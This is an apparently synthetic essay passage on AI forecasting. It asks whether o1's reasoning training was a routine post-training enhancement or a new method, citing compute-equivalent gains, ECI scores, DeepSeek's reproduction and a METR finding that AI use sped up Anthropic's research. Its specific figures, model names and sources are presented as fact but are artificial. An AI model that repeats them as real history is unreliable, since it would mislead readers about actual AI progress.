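Reasoning training may have been just another in a series of enhancements. It came after pretraining, used a modest fraction of the compute, and had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in the usual range. It used familiar components and traded inference compute for training compute at a familiar rate. On METR's older tasks, o1 showed no visible break in the trend. This is what one would expect if every enhancement looks impressive when it is new and people remember only the latest one as a revolution.

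This reading fits poorly with the years that followed. Voting and chain of thought raised scores once, and developers could not make them ten times better every few months. Reinforcement learning kept raising scores as OpenAI added more of it. The ECI rose by 11 points in the seven months between o1-preview and o3, which would have taken about 21 months at the old pace.

Christiano's "dry tinder" explains that speed better. Developers had spent so little on training after pretraining that they could increase it cheaply, while their base models grew larger and were trained on more and more worked reasoning. Once OpenAI showed that training on checked answers worked, others could reproduce much of the gain quickly, and DeepSeek did so in about four months. On this account, o1's gain came from ability, money and hardware that had accumulated for years.

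If that is right, the fast pace should end when the stored gain runs out. It hadn't ended by mid-2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5 on the ECI, almost exactly on the reasoning line. But a lasting fast pace wouldn't refute the stored-gain account, because other causes may have taken over. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report. If METR is right, growth since late 2025 is poor evidence of how much stored gain reasoning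 training released in 2024.

The remaining possibility is that o1 was a new method that people classed as a post-training enhancement only afterwards. Byrnes lists reasoning, along with tools and reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Testing a model with the best available prompts, votes and scaffolds, as people advised in 2023, would not have revealed what o1 could do. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning also exceeded Lifland and colleagues' cost limit for an enhancement. And the category of post-training enhancements was so broad that the next breakthrough was bound to fall within it, unless that breakthrough came from pretraining itself.

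The record from before 2024 counts somewhat against this last reading. Davidson and colleagues had already counted InstructGPT, which OpenAI made partly by reinforcement learning, as an enhancement, so o1 fit their category without broadening it. OpenAI's new steps were to reward correct answers to hard problems, let the model write at great length before answering, and spend far more compute on doing so.
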